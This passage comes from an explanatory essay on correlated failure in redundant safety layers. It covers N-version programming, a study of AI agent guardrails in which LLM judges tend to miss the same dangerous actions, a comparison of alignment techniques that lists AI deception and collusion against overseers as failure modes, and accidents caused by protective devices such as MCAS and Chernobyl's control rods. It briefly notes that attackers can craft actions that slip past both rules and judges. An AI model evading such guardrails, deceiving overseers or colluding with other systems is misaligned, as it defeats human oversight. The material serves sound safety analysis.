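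*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and could not discuss the task with each other. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from all of them. This produced 27 programs, nine from Virginia and 18 from Irvine.

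The experimenters then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program. Six never failed, and even the worst gave correct results in 99% of cases. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, there would have been fewer than 130 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

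In a million test cases, one Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one Irvine program failed 936 times. If these failures had been independent, both programs would have failed on the same case about twice. They did so 325 times, although their programmers had worked at universities on opposite sides of the country.

About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. These faults came from mistakes that people readily make on their own, not from the specification.

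Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some of them of misdescribing it. The experiment covered one problem, mostly inexperienced programmers, and programs of no more than about a thousand lines. Knight and Leveson concluded only that several versions may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that they are useless.

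The question has become practical again because AI models can now write many versions of a program cheaply, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes. Versions from a single model may share even more mistakes than versions from 27 students.

### Why some inputs defeat every version

In 1985 Eckhardt and Lee gave a mathematical explanation that requires no contact or copying between programmers. Some inputs are simply harder than others. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input *x*. For any one input, two independently written versions both fail with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, this becomes

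P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + (variance of θ).

The first term is the usual estimate, which multiplies the versions' failure probabilities as if they failed independently. The variance measures how much difficulty varies across inputs, and is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, the versions fail together more often than the first term predicts.

Suppose that several programmers, working separately, each write a version of the same program. Suppose also that 1 input in 50 is hard, and that each version fails on a random half of the hard inputs and on no others. Each version then fails on 1 input in 100. Two of them fail together on 1/50 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1 input in 200, compared with 1 in 10,000 if their failures were independent. A third version reduces this only to 1 in 400.

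Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to versions written by different methods, each with its own hard inputs. The covariance then replaces the variance. It measures how far the inputs hard for one method are also hard for the other. If the hard inputs are unrelated, the pair in the example fails 1 time in 10,000, as in the simple calculation. If no input is hard for both methods, the two never fail together. In principle, two versions can fail together less often than independent ones would, but this requires methods with different hard inputs, not just different people.

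### Guardrails for AI agents

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested whether the same problem affects guardrails that check an AI agent's actions before it carries them out. The study used 1,119 written examples, each labelled with the correct verdict. In 560 of them, the guardrail should block the action, such as leaking a password or destroying data. The rule layer was a set of 174 text patterns from Yang's own AgentTrust project. The other four layers were AI judges, language models that read each action and gave a verdict. One came from OpenAI and three from Anthropic.

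Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 dangerous actions. If their misses had been independent, they would both have missed 1.1% of the actions, but they both missed 5.2%, or 29 actions. The rule layer alone missed 13.4%, more than either judge, but combined with one of them it missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

Yang expresses such results as a number of *multiplication-equivalent layers*, meaning how many independent layers would give the joint miss rate actually observed. If *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates, the number is

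ln(joint miss rate) / ln(*g*).

For the two judges, this is ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3. Two independent layers would score 2, so the second judge adds about a third of what an independent layer would. Two equally accurate layers that miss exactly the same cases score 1, which is the minimum. If one layer is more accurate than the other, the minimum is somewhat higher.

The score depends partly on how the verdict "review", which sends an action to a human, is counted. In the table, it counts as a miss because the study had no human reviewer.

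| Guardrails | Number of layers | Multiplication-equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 2 | 1.22 to 1.44 |
| Three judges from one company | 3 | 1.46 |
| Four judges | 4 | 1.65 |
| Rules and one judge | 2 | 1.86 to 2.09 |
| Rules and four judges | 5 | 2.77 |

So four judges were worth less than two independent layers. The last figure is uncertain because only two actions got past all five layers. If "review" counts as a catch, pairs of judges score 1.21 to 1.57, and pairs of a rule and a judge score 1.80 to 2.13.

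Using judges from different companies helped little. Yang added a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which scored only 1.26 to 1.34 when paired with each of the others. The pattern also held when Yang collected the Anthropic verdicts again with fixed model versions. This mattered because, in the main collection, the service had used a different model version from the one requested for 50 of one judge's 112 batches.

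Shared difficulty explains part of the overlap, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would predict. Yang attributes between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses to it, depending on how one measures difficulty and counts "review". The data are not enough to identify the cause of the rest.

The study detected no connection between the rule layer's misses and the judges', but this does not show that rules and judges fail independently. Yang set limits in advance for how weak a connection would have to be to count as independence, and the data could not establish that the connection was that weak. Most pairs had too few joint misses to tell.

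The rule layer also had an advantage on two of the three collections of examples, because its developers had tuned it on one and patched it in response to the other. On the third, which covered cloud services and other subjects outside the default rules, it missed 52.9% of dangerous actions. On a fourth collection, from another research team, every layer missed most cases. The rule-plus-judge pairs there were only about halfway from complete overlap to independence, but still did better than pairs of judges.

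This study did not include an attacker who adapted to the guardrails. Someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, then look for wording that also gets past the judge. Yang cites an earlier study in which Alotaibi and colleagues tested a chatbot's seven-layer defence against an adapting attacker. All fifteen pairs of layers they could measure tended to fail together.

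### Shared weaknesses in alignment techniques

Alignment techniques are methods for making an AI system behave as its developers intend. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether different techniques would fail under the same conditions.

They consider seven conditions that could defeat a technique:

- *Cost:* developers will not accept the expense or the loss of performance.
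- *Capability:* AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps.
- *Deception:* models learn early in their development to pretend to be aligned.
- *Collusion:* AI systems cooperate against the people overseeing them.
- *Emergent misalignment:* training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
- *Judging:* checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
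- *Generalisation:* a model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

Their table gives these results:

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and developers train the model towards those rated highly | Capability, deception, emergent misalignment, judging, generalisation |
| AI feedback | Another model rates the answers by written principles | Capability, deception, collusion, emergent misalignment, judging, generalisation |
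| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | Capability, deception, collusion, emergent misalignment, judging, generalisation |
| Debate | Two models argue before a human judge | Capability, collusion, emergent misalignment, judging, generalisation; cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and change patterns inside the model linked to traits such as honesty | Deception, generalisation |
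| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals | Cost; capability and collusion unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, and developers train a stronger AI on the result | Cost, generalisation |

The three cheapest techniques to use (human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training) share five weaknesses, so stacking them may add little protection where any of those weaknesses applies. Debate and representation engineering share only one, generalisation, so Dung and Mai consider them a promising combination if developers can make them work together.

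This comparison rests almost entirely on argument. Dung and Mai call it exploratory, and they did not run any two techniques on the same cases to count how often both failed. Some entries have experimental support. For example, other researchers have produced emergent misalignment in models that had already received standard alignment training. Dung and Mai extend that result to AI feedback because AI feedback changes a model in much the same way as human feedback, which is plausible but untested. Other entries depend on close judgement. Dung and Mai mark iterated amplification in the table as not prone to deception or collusion, but write in the text that it may be prone to both.

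The number of shared weaknesses also doesn't measure how often two techniques will fail together. Two techniques that share one likely weakness could fail together more often than two that share five unlikely ones. An entry means only that the technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under that condition, so two techniques with the same entry might still fail in different cases. The comparison can help choose which combinations to test, but it cannot provide a beta factor.

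### Judging a layer by what it adds

Layers are usefully different when they fail for different reasons. A second set of cables needs a route that the same fire cannot reach, and a backup generator needs controls that do not rely on the supply it replaces. Among guardrails, a text rule and an AI judge examine an action in different ways, but two AI judges from different companies apparently have difficulty judging many of the same actions. Layers from separate teams, brands or universities may still fail for the same reasons.

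A layer can also differ from the others and still perform poorly. A rule layer that misses 53% of unfamiliar dangers will let through about half of those its partner misses, even if the two layers are independent. A new layer's value depends on how many dangers it would stop that the existing layers miss. This number determines Δ*m*, the fall in the overall miss rate, in the earlier rule for when a layer is worth adding.

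Yang measured this by counting, for each of the four possible sets of three judges, the dangerous actions that all three missed but an extra layer caught. Across the four sets, the rule layer caught 86 and a fourth judge caught 22. When "review" counted as a catch, the totals were closer, at 31 and 21.

A layer's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to other layers. An extra pack of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but added nothing to any set of three judges because the judges already caught the same actions. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 85.7% of dangers on its own, but caught nine that a set of three judges had missed.

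This test gets harder to carry out as a stack improves, because fewer joint misses remain to test a new layer on. For the most demanding systems, it becomes impossible. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability such systems require. Designers then have to look for shared causes of failure directly. Knight and Leveson note that hardware engineers already do this and change the design to remove the causes they find, and suggest that software may need similar techniques.

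## Protective devices that start or worsen accidents

Some safety layers create new dangers or turn a small fault into a large one. This harm, *h* in the earlier rule for adding a layer, is hard to estimate in advance because it depends on how the layer interacts with everything around it.

### The loose plates at Fermi 1

The zirconium lining that blocked the coolant at Fermi 1 was meant to make a meltdown less dangerous. In a fast reactor, melted fuel that collects in a heap can restart the chain reaction. In 1956 the committee that advised the US Atomic Energy Commission on reactor safety wrote that it had not seen enough evidence that the containment would survive such a restart. The commission issued a construction permit the same year. Flanagan (2019) writes in *Overview of Past U.S. SFR Operations Experience* that the designers added six zirconium plates beneath the core in 1959 to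 split any falling molten fuel into pieces too small to react.

The plates were triangular sheets about a millimetre thick. Three screws held each one to the side of a steel cone that turned the incoming sodium upwards into the core. Lochbaum (2013), in *Meltdown Proof*, reports the later theory that the pressure of the flowing sodium tore two of them off their screws.

Signs of trouble appeared months before the accident. In June 1966 the sodium leaving some fuel assemblies was 20% to 25% hotter than expected, and in August it was 40% to 47% hotter than the sodium leaving the others. Staff suspected faulty temperature sensors and moved four assemblies to new positions to check. The hot spots moved at each start-up, but they didn't follow the assemblies. Flanagan explains that the sodium had apparently swept a loose plate under different assemblies each time.

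On 5 October the reactor had reached 34 megawatts of heat, about a sixth of its licensed maximum, when radiation alarms sounded. Calculations and experiments later suggested that a plate had cut off about 97% of the coolant flow through two fuel assemblies. Nearly 40% of one assembly and about 25% of the other had melted.

Finding the cause took more than two years, partly because liquid sodium is opaque. Costello (1968), in *Compilation of Current Technical Experience at Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant*, describes a crumpled plate that workers removed in March 1968 and tests that reasonably confirmed it could have caused the melting. Workers later drained the reactor and found a second loose plate, which had a broad flat surface. Costello (1969), in a later issue of the same series, judged the second plate the more likely cause, although nobody knew when it had come loose.

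A simpler design would have avoided this accident. The owners removed the remaining plates and did not replace them because, Lochbaum reports, engineers had by then concluded that the complete loss of coolant flow the plates were meant for could not happen. The designers did not know this in 1959, but they could still have seen that a thin sheet held by three screws in fast-flowing coolant might come off. Lochbaum argues that asking "what if" a plate broke loose could have prevented the meltdown.

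The owners also fitted guards over the fuel inlets in the high-pressure part of the core. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969) calls these an improvement in safety. Later reactors of this type have several openings in each fuel inlet, so one loose object cannot block them all. According to the NRC, the reactor restarted in July 1970 and ran until August 1972, although Dulac and colleagues write that the accident permanently disabled it.

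### When the machinery that manages redundancy fails

Redundant devices need a system that compares them, identifies which has failed and switches to another. This system can be more complicated than the devices it manages.

*Development and Flight Test Experiences With a Flight-Crucial Digital Control System* (Mackall, 1988) describes an experimental F-16 fighter that NASA, the US Air Force and the Navy tested together. Earlier aircraft had needed at least four computer channels to continue a mission after any two failures. The engineers wanted to use only three, which would cost less to buy and maintain. But if the two channels left after a first failure disagree, a vote cannot settle which is right, so the system needs another way to choose. The specification required a 95% chance of staying fully operational after a second failure of a similar device. The designers also provided an analog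 backup that did not depend on the digital software.

Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* reports that every software problem in the flight tests came from errors in managing the redundancy, while the much simpler control software worked perfectly. Its mention of two versions of the control system does not match the three channels and separate backup that Mackall describes.

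The computer scientist John Rushby later described how, on the programme's Flight 44, each of the three channels declared that the others had failed, although no hardware had broken. The channels ran on separate clocks and so read the sensors at slightly different moments. With some noise in the readings, the differences became large enough to trigger the declarations. The analog backup did not take over because its designers had not expected two channels to fail at once, and the pilot flew home on a single digital channel.

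Synchronizing the channels would have removed this disagreement, but a failure of their shared clock could then affect all of them. An aircraft that cannot fly without its computers needs some redundancy, so the practical aim is to keep the part that manages the redundancy simple enough to test thoroughly.

Amazon Web Services, which rents computing to other companies, had a similar failure on 19 and 20 October 2025. It began with DynamoDB, a database that many of Amazon's other services in northern Virginia depend on. Programs find the database by looking up its name in DNS, the internet's address system. One Amazon program regularly makes a new plan for which addresses DNS should list. Three copies of another program, called enactors, independently apply the newest plan from separate locations. Any one of them can do this alone, so updates should continue if a location fails.

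Amazon's published summary gives this sequence:

1. One enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force and began to apply it, but unusual delays held it up.
2. Newer plans appeared in the meantime, and another enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The delayed enactor, still relying on its original check, replaced the newer plan for the database with its own old one.
4. The faster enactor began its routine clean-up of very old plans and deleted the one that was now in use.

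The database's name then no longer led to an address. The deletion also left the records in a state that no enactor could repair, so engineers had to correct them by hand. The database was unreachable for nearly three hours, and some services that depended on it did not recover until the afternoon.

Another protective system prolonged the trouble. Amazon's load balancers, which spread traffic among servers, run health checks and take failing machines out of service. During the recovery, new machines came into use before their network connections were ready. They alternately failed and passed the checks, and the automatic system removed capacity that was working. Engineers restored that capacity by turning off automatic removal.

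A single enactor could not have collided with another. If it had stopped, the old addresses would have stayed in place and slowly gone out of date, which for a short time is much better than having no addresses. Amazon could also keep all three enactors, make each one check the age of its plan again when it writes, and add a rule against deleting any plan in use. After the outage, Amazon switched off this automation worldwide until it could fix the fault, and said it would limit how much capacity a load balancer's health checks could remove at once.

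### The emergency shutdown at Chernobyl

The accident at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 happened during a test of a safety measure. The plant's diesel generators would need time to start if outside power failed, and the staff wanted to know whether a turbine that was still spinning could drive the cooling pumps in the meantime. When the test began, the reactor was producing about 200 megawatts of heat, far below the planned 700 or more. To keep it running, the operators had withdrawn nearly all of its control rods.

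At 1:23:40 am an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, which drives control rods into the core to absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction. Power surged within seconds, and explosions destroyed the reactor.

INSAG-7, the 1992 report of the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers, explains how shutting down the Chernobyl reactor could raise its power. Most of the control rods had a length of graphite hanging below the part that absorbs neutrons. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, so having graphite in the channel while a rod was withdrawn increased the effect of inserting the absorber. But the graphite was shorter than the core, and when a rod was fully withdrawn there was more than a metre of water above and below the graphite. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the channel while the absorber was still entering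 at the top. The reaction therefore sped up in the lower part of the core for the first few seconds of an insertion that took at least 18 seconds.

This usually did no harm, because enough rods were already partly inserted. The operating rules required the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core, and that night there were eight or fewer. The operators knew this minimum mainly as a rule for keeping power evenly spread, and nobody had made clear to them that the emergency shutdown also depended on it. Engineers had seen the effect in 1983, in tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's own Unit 4, but had not corrected the rods.

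INSAG-7 leaves open how much of the surge the rods caused. In this type of reactor, power also rises when the cooling water boils, and the pumps were slowing down as the test ran. The rods may have started the surge or strengthened one that had already begun.

After the accident, engineers corrected the rods at the other reactors of this type without adding a safety layer. They changed the rods so that no column of water remained beneath the graphite, and they made the shutdown faster. They also changed the fuel and added fixed absorbers to the core, which made boiling less dangerous.

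### The cooling valves at Fukushima Unit 1

Unit 1 at Fukushima had two isolation condensers to cool the reactor in an emergency. Steam from the reactor passes through tubes in a tank of water, condenses, and runs back by gravity. The condensers need only open valves, not pumps, so they are well suited to a plant without power.

The pipes carry reactor steam outside the containment, so a broken pipe could release radioactive steam. A detection circuit therefore closed the valves if it sensed a break. The circuit could not detect a break without power, so the designers made it close the valves if it lost power as well.

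When the earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut the plant's outside power, both condensers started automatically. They cooled the reactor so quickly that the operators stopped them after about ten minutes. A rule limited cooling to 55°C an hour to protect the reactor vessel from stress, so the operators then ran one condenser on and off. They had just closed one of its valves again when the tsunami struck.

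When the detection circuit lost battery power, it sent a signal to close the valves. The valves inside the containment ran on a different power supply that was failing at almost the same time, and nobody could tell how far they had moved. The control room's valve position lamps had also gone out. According to the Japanese government's investigation committee, managers on the site and in Tokyo believed for hours that the condenser was still cooling the reactor.

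Some battery power returned at about 6:18 pm, and the operators saw from the lamps that two outer valves were closed. They opened both and saw a little steam, but closed one a few minutes later because they feared that the condenser tank had run dry. Months later, the plant's owner found the two condenser tanks about 65% and 85% full, compared with a normal level of 80%, so the condensers had removed little heat after the tsunami.

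The cooling stopped partly because the operators had shut one valve themselves, but they had meant to reopen it within minutes. The automatic closure shut the other valves too, including some inside the containment where nobody could reach them, so reopening that one valve was no longer enough to restore cooling.

A simpler circuit that left the valves where they were when power failed would have made cooling easier to restore. It would have been worse only if a pipe had broken at about the time the power was lost.

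### Safe against what?

The designers of that circuit could fairly have called it *fail-safe*, which means that a device goes to a safe state when it breaks or loses power. No state of the condenser valves was safe in every situation:

| When control power fails | A pipe has broken | The pipes are intact and the core needs cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Valves close | Leak stops | Core loses this source of cooling |
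| Valves stay open | Radioactive steam escapes | Cooling continues |

The designers had protected the plant against a leak. On the day, the pipes were apparently intact and the danger was an overheating core.

Makers of electric door locks call a lock "fail-safe" if it unlocks when the power goes off and "fail-secure" if it stays locked. A fail-safe lock lets people escape from a fire, but it is wrong for a bank vault, which has to keep burglars out even when the power is off.

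Calling a device fail-safe is useful only if it is clear which danger the device guards against and under what conditions its action helps. A train's air brakes come on when air pressure is lost, and a stopped train is safe from nearly every danger, though not in a burning tunnel. Shutting down a reactor can be dangerous even when the final state is safe, as at Chernobyl, where the reactor would have been safe with every rod in the core but first had to withstand the initial seconds of the shutdown.

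Some machines have no safe state to fall back on. An airliner cannot stop in mid-air, so a protective system that takes over its controls has to identify danger correctly.

### Wide authority and bad input

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward. When the nose was already steeply raised, the new engines made it easier for a pilot to pull it up further, which can cause a stall. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down in this situation by tilting the horizontal part of the tail.

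The first version of MCAS could tilt the horizontal stabiliser by 0.6 degrees at a time, and acted only if two kinds of measurement both indicated an extreme manoeuvre. Flight tests then suggested that the aircraft needed help at low speeds too. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped one of the measurements. This left MCAS relying on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

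On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a replacement angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. After the crew retracted the flaps, the automatic MCAS system pushed the nose down. The captain used the trim switches to bring it back up, but MCAS could act again five seconds after each correction. This cycle repeated more than 20 times. The captain then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were smaller, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's investigators found that Boeing had expected pilots to recognise and correct such a fault quickly, but that neither the manuals nor the training had told them about MCAS. On 10 March 2019 another false reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

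Boeing could have avoided both crashes by using the two angle-of-attack sensors already on the aircraft. The version of MCAS that US regulators approved in 2020 compares them and does nothing if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the control column. Comparing the sensors changes the voting from one-out-of-one to two-out-of-two. MCAS is therefore more likely to miss a high angle, which is acceptable because pilots can still fly and land a 737 MAX without it.

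CrowdStrike's Falcon, the security program that crashed millions of Windows computers on 19 July 2024, also had wide authority. It watches for attacks, and part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can see and stop malicious programs that would otherwise hide from it. A fault in the kernel can crash the whole machine, whereas a fault in an ordinary program normally closes only that program.

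CrowdStrike often sends new detection rules to its Falcon security software so that customers are protected soon after a new kind of attack appears. According to the company's analysis of the failure, the rules for one kind of attack could use 21 pieces of information, but Falcon supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted any value for the 21st, so neither testing nor months of use had exposed the mismatch. When a new rule required a specific value, Falcon tried to read it from beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

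CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had affected 8.5 million machines, by Microsoft's estimate, including computers at airlines, hospitals and banks. Many crashed each time they started, before they could download a correction, so staff had to repair them one at a time.

A program that checked new rules before release should have caught the error. But both the program and the rule were written on the assumption that Falcon would supply 21 pieces of information, so the program approved the file. The safety product and the layer meant to make it safe had a shared blind spot of the kind described in the previous section.

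The code needed only a check that it was not reading past the end of the list. Sending the rule to a few thousand machines first would also have limited the damage, whatever the fault. CrowdStrike has since adopted both measures. Gradual release leaves the customers who receive a rule last exposed to new attacks for longer. For most rules, a delay of a few hours probably matters much less than the risk of disabling every customer's machines at once, and the company could make an exception for an attack that is already spreading.

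### Counting the accidents that did not happen

These cases are a biased sample because successes get less attention than failures. Governments do not open inquiries when a relief valve keeps a tank from bursting, and the press does not report the intrusions that Falcon blocks. A list of famous accidents cannot show how often protective devices do harm, or whether they do more harm than good. Both questions require counting the successes as well.

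The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, attributes more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to car airbags that inflated in low-speed crashes, nearly all of them in older models. It also estimates that frontal airbags had saved about 50,000 lives by 2017. Because the people saved can't be identified, this estimate comes from comparing how often people die in similar crashes with and without an airbag. Such comparisons are open to error, but even if the true number were a tenth as large, airbags would have saved many more people than they killed. Manufacturers still made them inflate less forcefully from the late 1990s, since the net benefit did not justify accepting deaths that a better design could prevent.

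Software companies could make a cleaner comparison by releasing updates to customers in random order. CrowdStrike, for example, could compare crashes and successful attacks on machines that had a new rule with those on machines still waiting for it.

Serious accidents at nuclear plants are too rare to compare in this way, but smaller events are common enough. The NRC has a programme that estimates how likely each reported fault or shutdown was to lead to core damage. Analysts could use such records to sort the actions of a safety layer into responses to real demands and spurious trips, and then estimate how much each action raised or lowered the risk. The result would depend on their models, including assumptions about shared causes.

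The harm MCAS can do is better known than its benefit. After the Lion Air crash, the US aviation regulator estimated that the MAX fleet might have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not correct the system. Flight recorder data could help estimate the benefit by showing how often airline crews reach the steep angles at which MCAS is supposed to act. If they almost never do, a version of MCAS that can cause a crash is very hard to justify.

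No such count is possible for the plates at Fermi 1. The reactor had only one set, which caused one accident and never had to catch a falling core. A single event is weak evidence of how often plates like these would come loose. But if the engineers were right that the coolant flow could not stop completely, guarding against a complete stoppage had no benefit to offset even a small chance that the plates would block coolant flow to the fuel.

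## How false alarms change the way people respond

A false alarm can make people respond slowly to the next alarm, or not at all. Even a detector that never misses a danger may then fail to protect anyone. When a danger is rare, nearly all the alarms for it can be false.

### Why most alarms for rare dangers are false

Suppose a detector catches 99% of dangers and wrongly sounds in 1% of safe cases. If danger is present in 1 case in 10,000, a million cases will include:

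- 100 dangerous cases, in which the detector sounds 99 times;
- 999,900 safe cases, in which it sounds 9,999 times.

The detector sounds 10,098 times in all, and only 99 of those alarms are true, or about 1%.

In general, if *p* is the base rate, *h* the share of dangers the detector catches and *f* the share of safe cases in which it sounds, the share of alarms that are true is

*ph* / [*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*].

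Researchers call this share the *positive predictive value*. For the same detector, it changes greatly with the base rate:

| Danger is present in | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|
| 1 case in 10 | 92% |
| 1 case in 100 | 50% |
| 1 case in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 case in 10,000 | 1% |

Catching more dangers would hardly make the alarms more reliable. At the lowest base rate, even if a detector caught every danger, only 1% of its alarms would be true. For half of its alarms to be true, the detector would have to sound in only about 1 in 10,000 safe cases instead of 1 in 100.

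An alarm that is right 1% of the time is still informative if the chance of danger before it sounds is 1 in 10,000, because the chance afterwards is 100 times higher. Responding is worthwhile on average when the share of true alarms, multiplied by the loss that a response prevents when the danger is real, is greater than the burden of responding. With 1% of alarms true, that loss has to be more than 100 times the burden. Walking to the kitchen to look for a fire easily meets this test, but evacuating a hospital might not.

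The value of a more sensitive detector also depends on how people respond to its alarms. Suppose a detector catches 90% of dangers and people answer 95% of its alarms, so they deal with about 86% of dangers. An engineer then lowers the detection threshold so that the detector catches 99%, but the extra false alarms lead people to answer only 60% of alarms. People now deal with about 59% of dangers, even though the detector catches more of them.

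### The cry-wolf effect

The tendency to respond less after false alarms is called the *cry-wolf effect*, after the fable of the shepherd boy. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, author of *Cry Wolf* (1984), studied it by threatening volunteers with an electric shock, cancelling it, and later repeating the threat. Physical signs of fear, such as a faster heartbeat, were weaker the second time. Because people who feel less afraid may still take precautions, Breznitz also let volunteers protect themselves during three minutes of staged warnings. Most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began.

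Later experiments measured how often people act on alarms of known accuracy. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the alarms' accuracy, which is called *probability matching*. The rest answered all of the alarms or none.

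Probability matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true, a person who matches that rate by answering a random 75% of them is right 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, of the time. A person who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time. If only 25% are true, matching is again right 62.5% of the time and ignoring every alarm is right 75% of the time, so ignoring them all is better if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful.

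Some people do work this out. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, had 56 students run a simulated chemical plant. The students did sums to order chemicals while deciding whether to rework containers that an alarm had marked as faulty. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were true. The students practised with the alarm and then saw its actual error rates. They earned two points for each correct decision about a container and lost two for each wrong one.

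By the second half of the experiment, 35 of the 56 students were either answering or ignoring at least 90% of alarms. In the three groups whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 of 35 students ignored nearly all of them, three answered nearly all, and the other 16 answered some, usually more than expected from probability matching, which means answering alarms at the rate they are true. The average response rate in those three groups almost exactly fit probability matching, but it largely reflected a mixture of students who ignored nearly all alarms and students who did not.

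Ignoring the alarms was sensible in this experiment because a missed fault carried no greater penalty than a needless repair, and students who ignored alarms had more time for the other task. In a real plant, a missed fault may cost thousands of times more than a needless repair, and ignoring alarms would be a serious mistake.

The students also had no way to check an alarm. In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let 80 students check the container's true condition, which took about eight seconds and stopped work on the other task. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Of the 32 students whose alarms were true only 10% or 30% of the time, only two ignored more than half of them in the second block. Most checked nearly every alarm, and the group with the least accurate alarms made the right decision after 98% of them. But checking left less time for other work, and students in the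 three groups with the least accurate alarms completed about 19% fewer chemical orders than students in the first experiment.

In a third experiment, making the check take about 14 seconds changed little. But when the experimenters added another task in a fourth, students began to ignore alarms again. Being able to check an alarm therefore helps only if people have time to do it.

Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, combined results from 22 studies in which people did two tasks at once with an imperfect aid. For every 10-point rise in the percentage of alarms that were true, the percentage that people acted on without checking rose by about 7 points. Where people could check alarms, they did so less often as the alarms became more accurate. Acting without checking became the more common response when about 70% of alarms were true. The 70% figure is uncertain because only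 three of the studies reported how often people checked.

### Compliance and reliance

An alarm gives information both when it sounds and when it is silent. The researcher Joachim Meyer used the term *compliance* for acting when an alarm sounds and *reliance* for not acting while it is silent. A driver who brakes at a collision warning is complying with it, while one who stops watching the road because no warning has sounded is relying on it.

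In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, because they say nothing about whether silence is safe. Misses should reduce only reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students, who used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched a hard-to-read gauge for failures. There were 80 trials of 30 seconds each, and half of them contained a failure. One group had no aid, and the others had an alarm with one of three records:

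- The perfect alarm sounded for all 40 failures and never at other times.
- The false-alarm-prone alarm also sounded for all 40 failures, but it sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without one.
- The miss-prone alarm never sounded falsely, but it missed 32 of the 40 failures.

Both imperfect alarms were therefore right in 60% of trials, and participants knew which kind of error to expect.

| Alarm | Average time to report a failure | Time when the alarm had correctly sounded |
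|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 seconds | No alarm |
| Perfect | 0.42 seconds | 0.41 seconds |
| False-alarm-prone | 1.91 seconds | 1.69 seconds |
| Miss-prone | 0.88 seconds | 0.37 seconds |

Misses had the effect the theory predicts. Students with the miss-prone alarm watched the gauge more closely while the alarm was silent, but responded at once when it sounded. False alarms, however, reduced both compliance and reliance. Students with the false-alarm-prone alarm took four times as long to respond to a true alarm as those with the perfect one. They also did worse at the joystick task while the alarm was silent, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge even though this alarm never missed a failure. On the gauge task, they were slower and less accurate than students with no alarm.

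Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms do wider damage than misses because they are easier to notice. A person who checks a false alarm sees the error immediately, whereas a miss may go unnoticed, so false alarms may give the impression that the whole device is unreliable. But each group in their experiment had only eight students, and half of the trials contained a failure, a far higher rate than most operators ever see.

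Other experiments found less damage. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students left nearly all of the unmarked containers alone as long as silence was usually right, however many false alarms they had received. They could not check a container, so distrusting the alarm would have given them nothing useful to do while it was silent. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots fly a simple tracking task while an alert warned of other aircraft. In one experiment the alert made as many misses as false alarms, and in another it made four times as many false alarms as misses. Pilots complied less with the second alert, but they judged conflicts more accurately and tracked better, so the extra false alarms were worth accepting in exchange for fewer misses.

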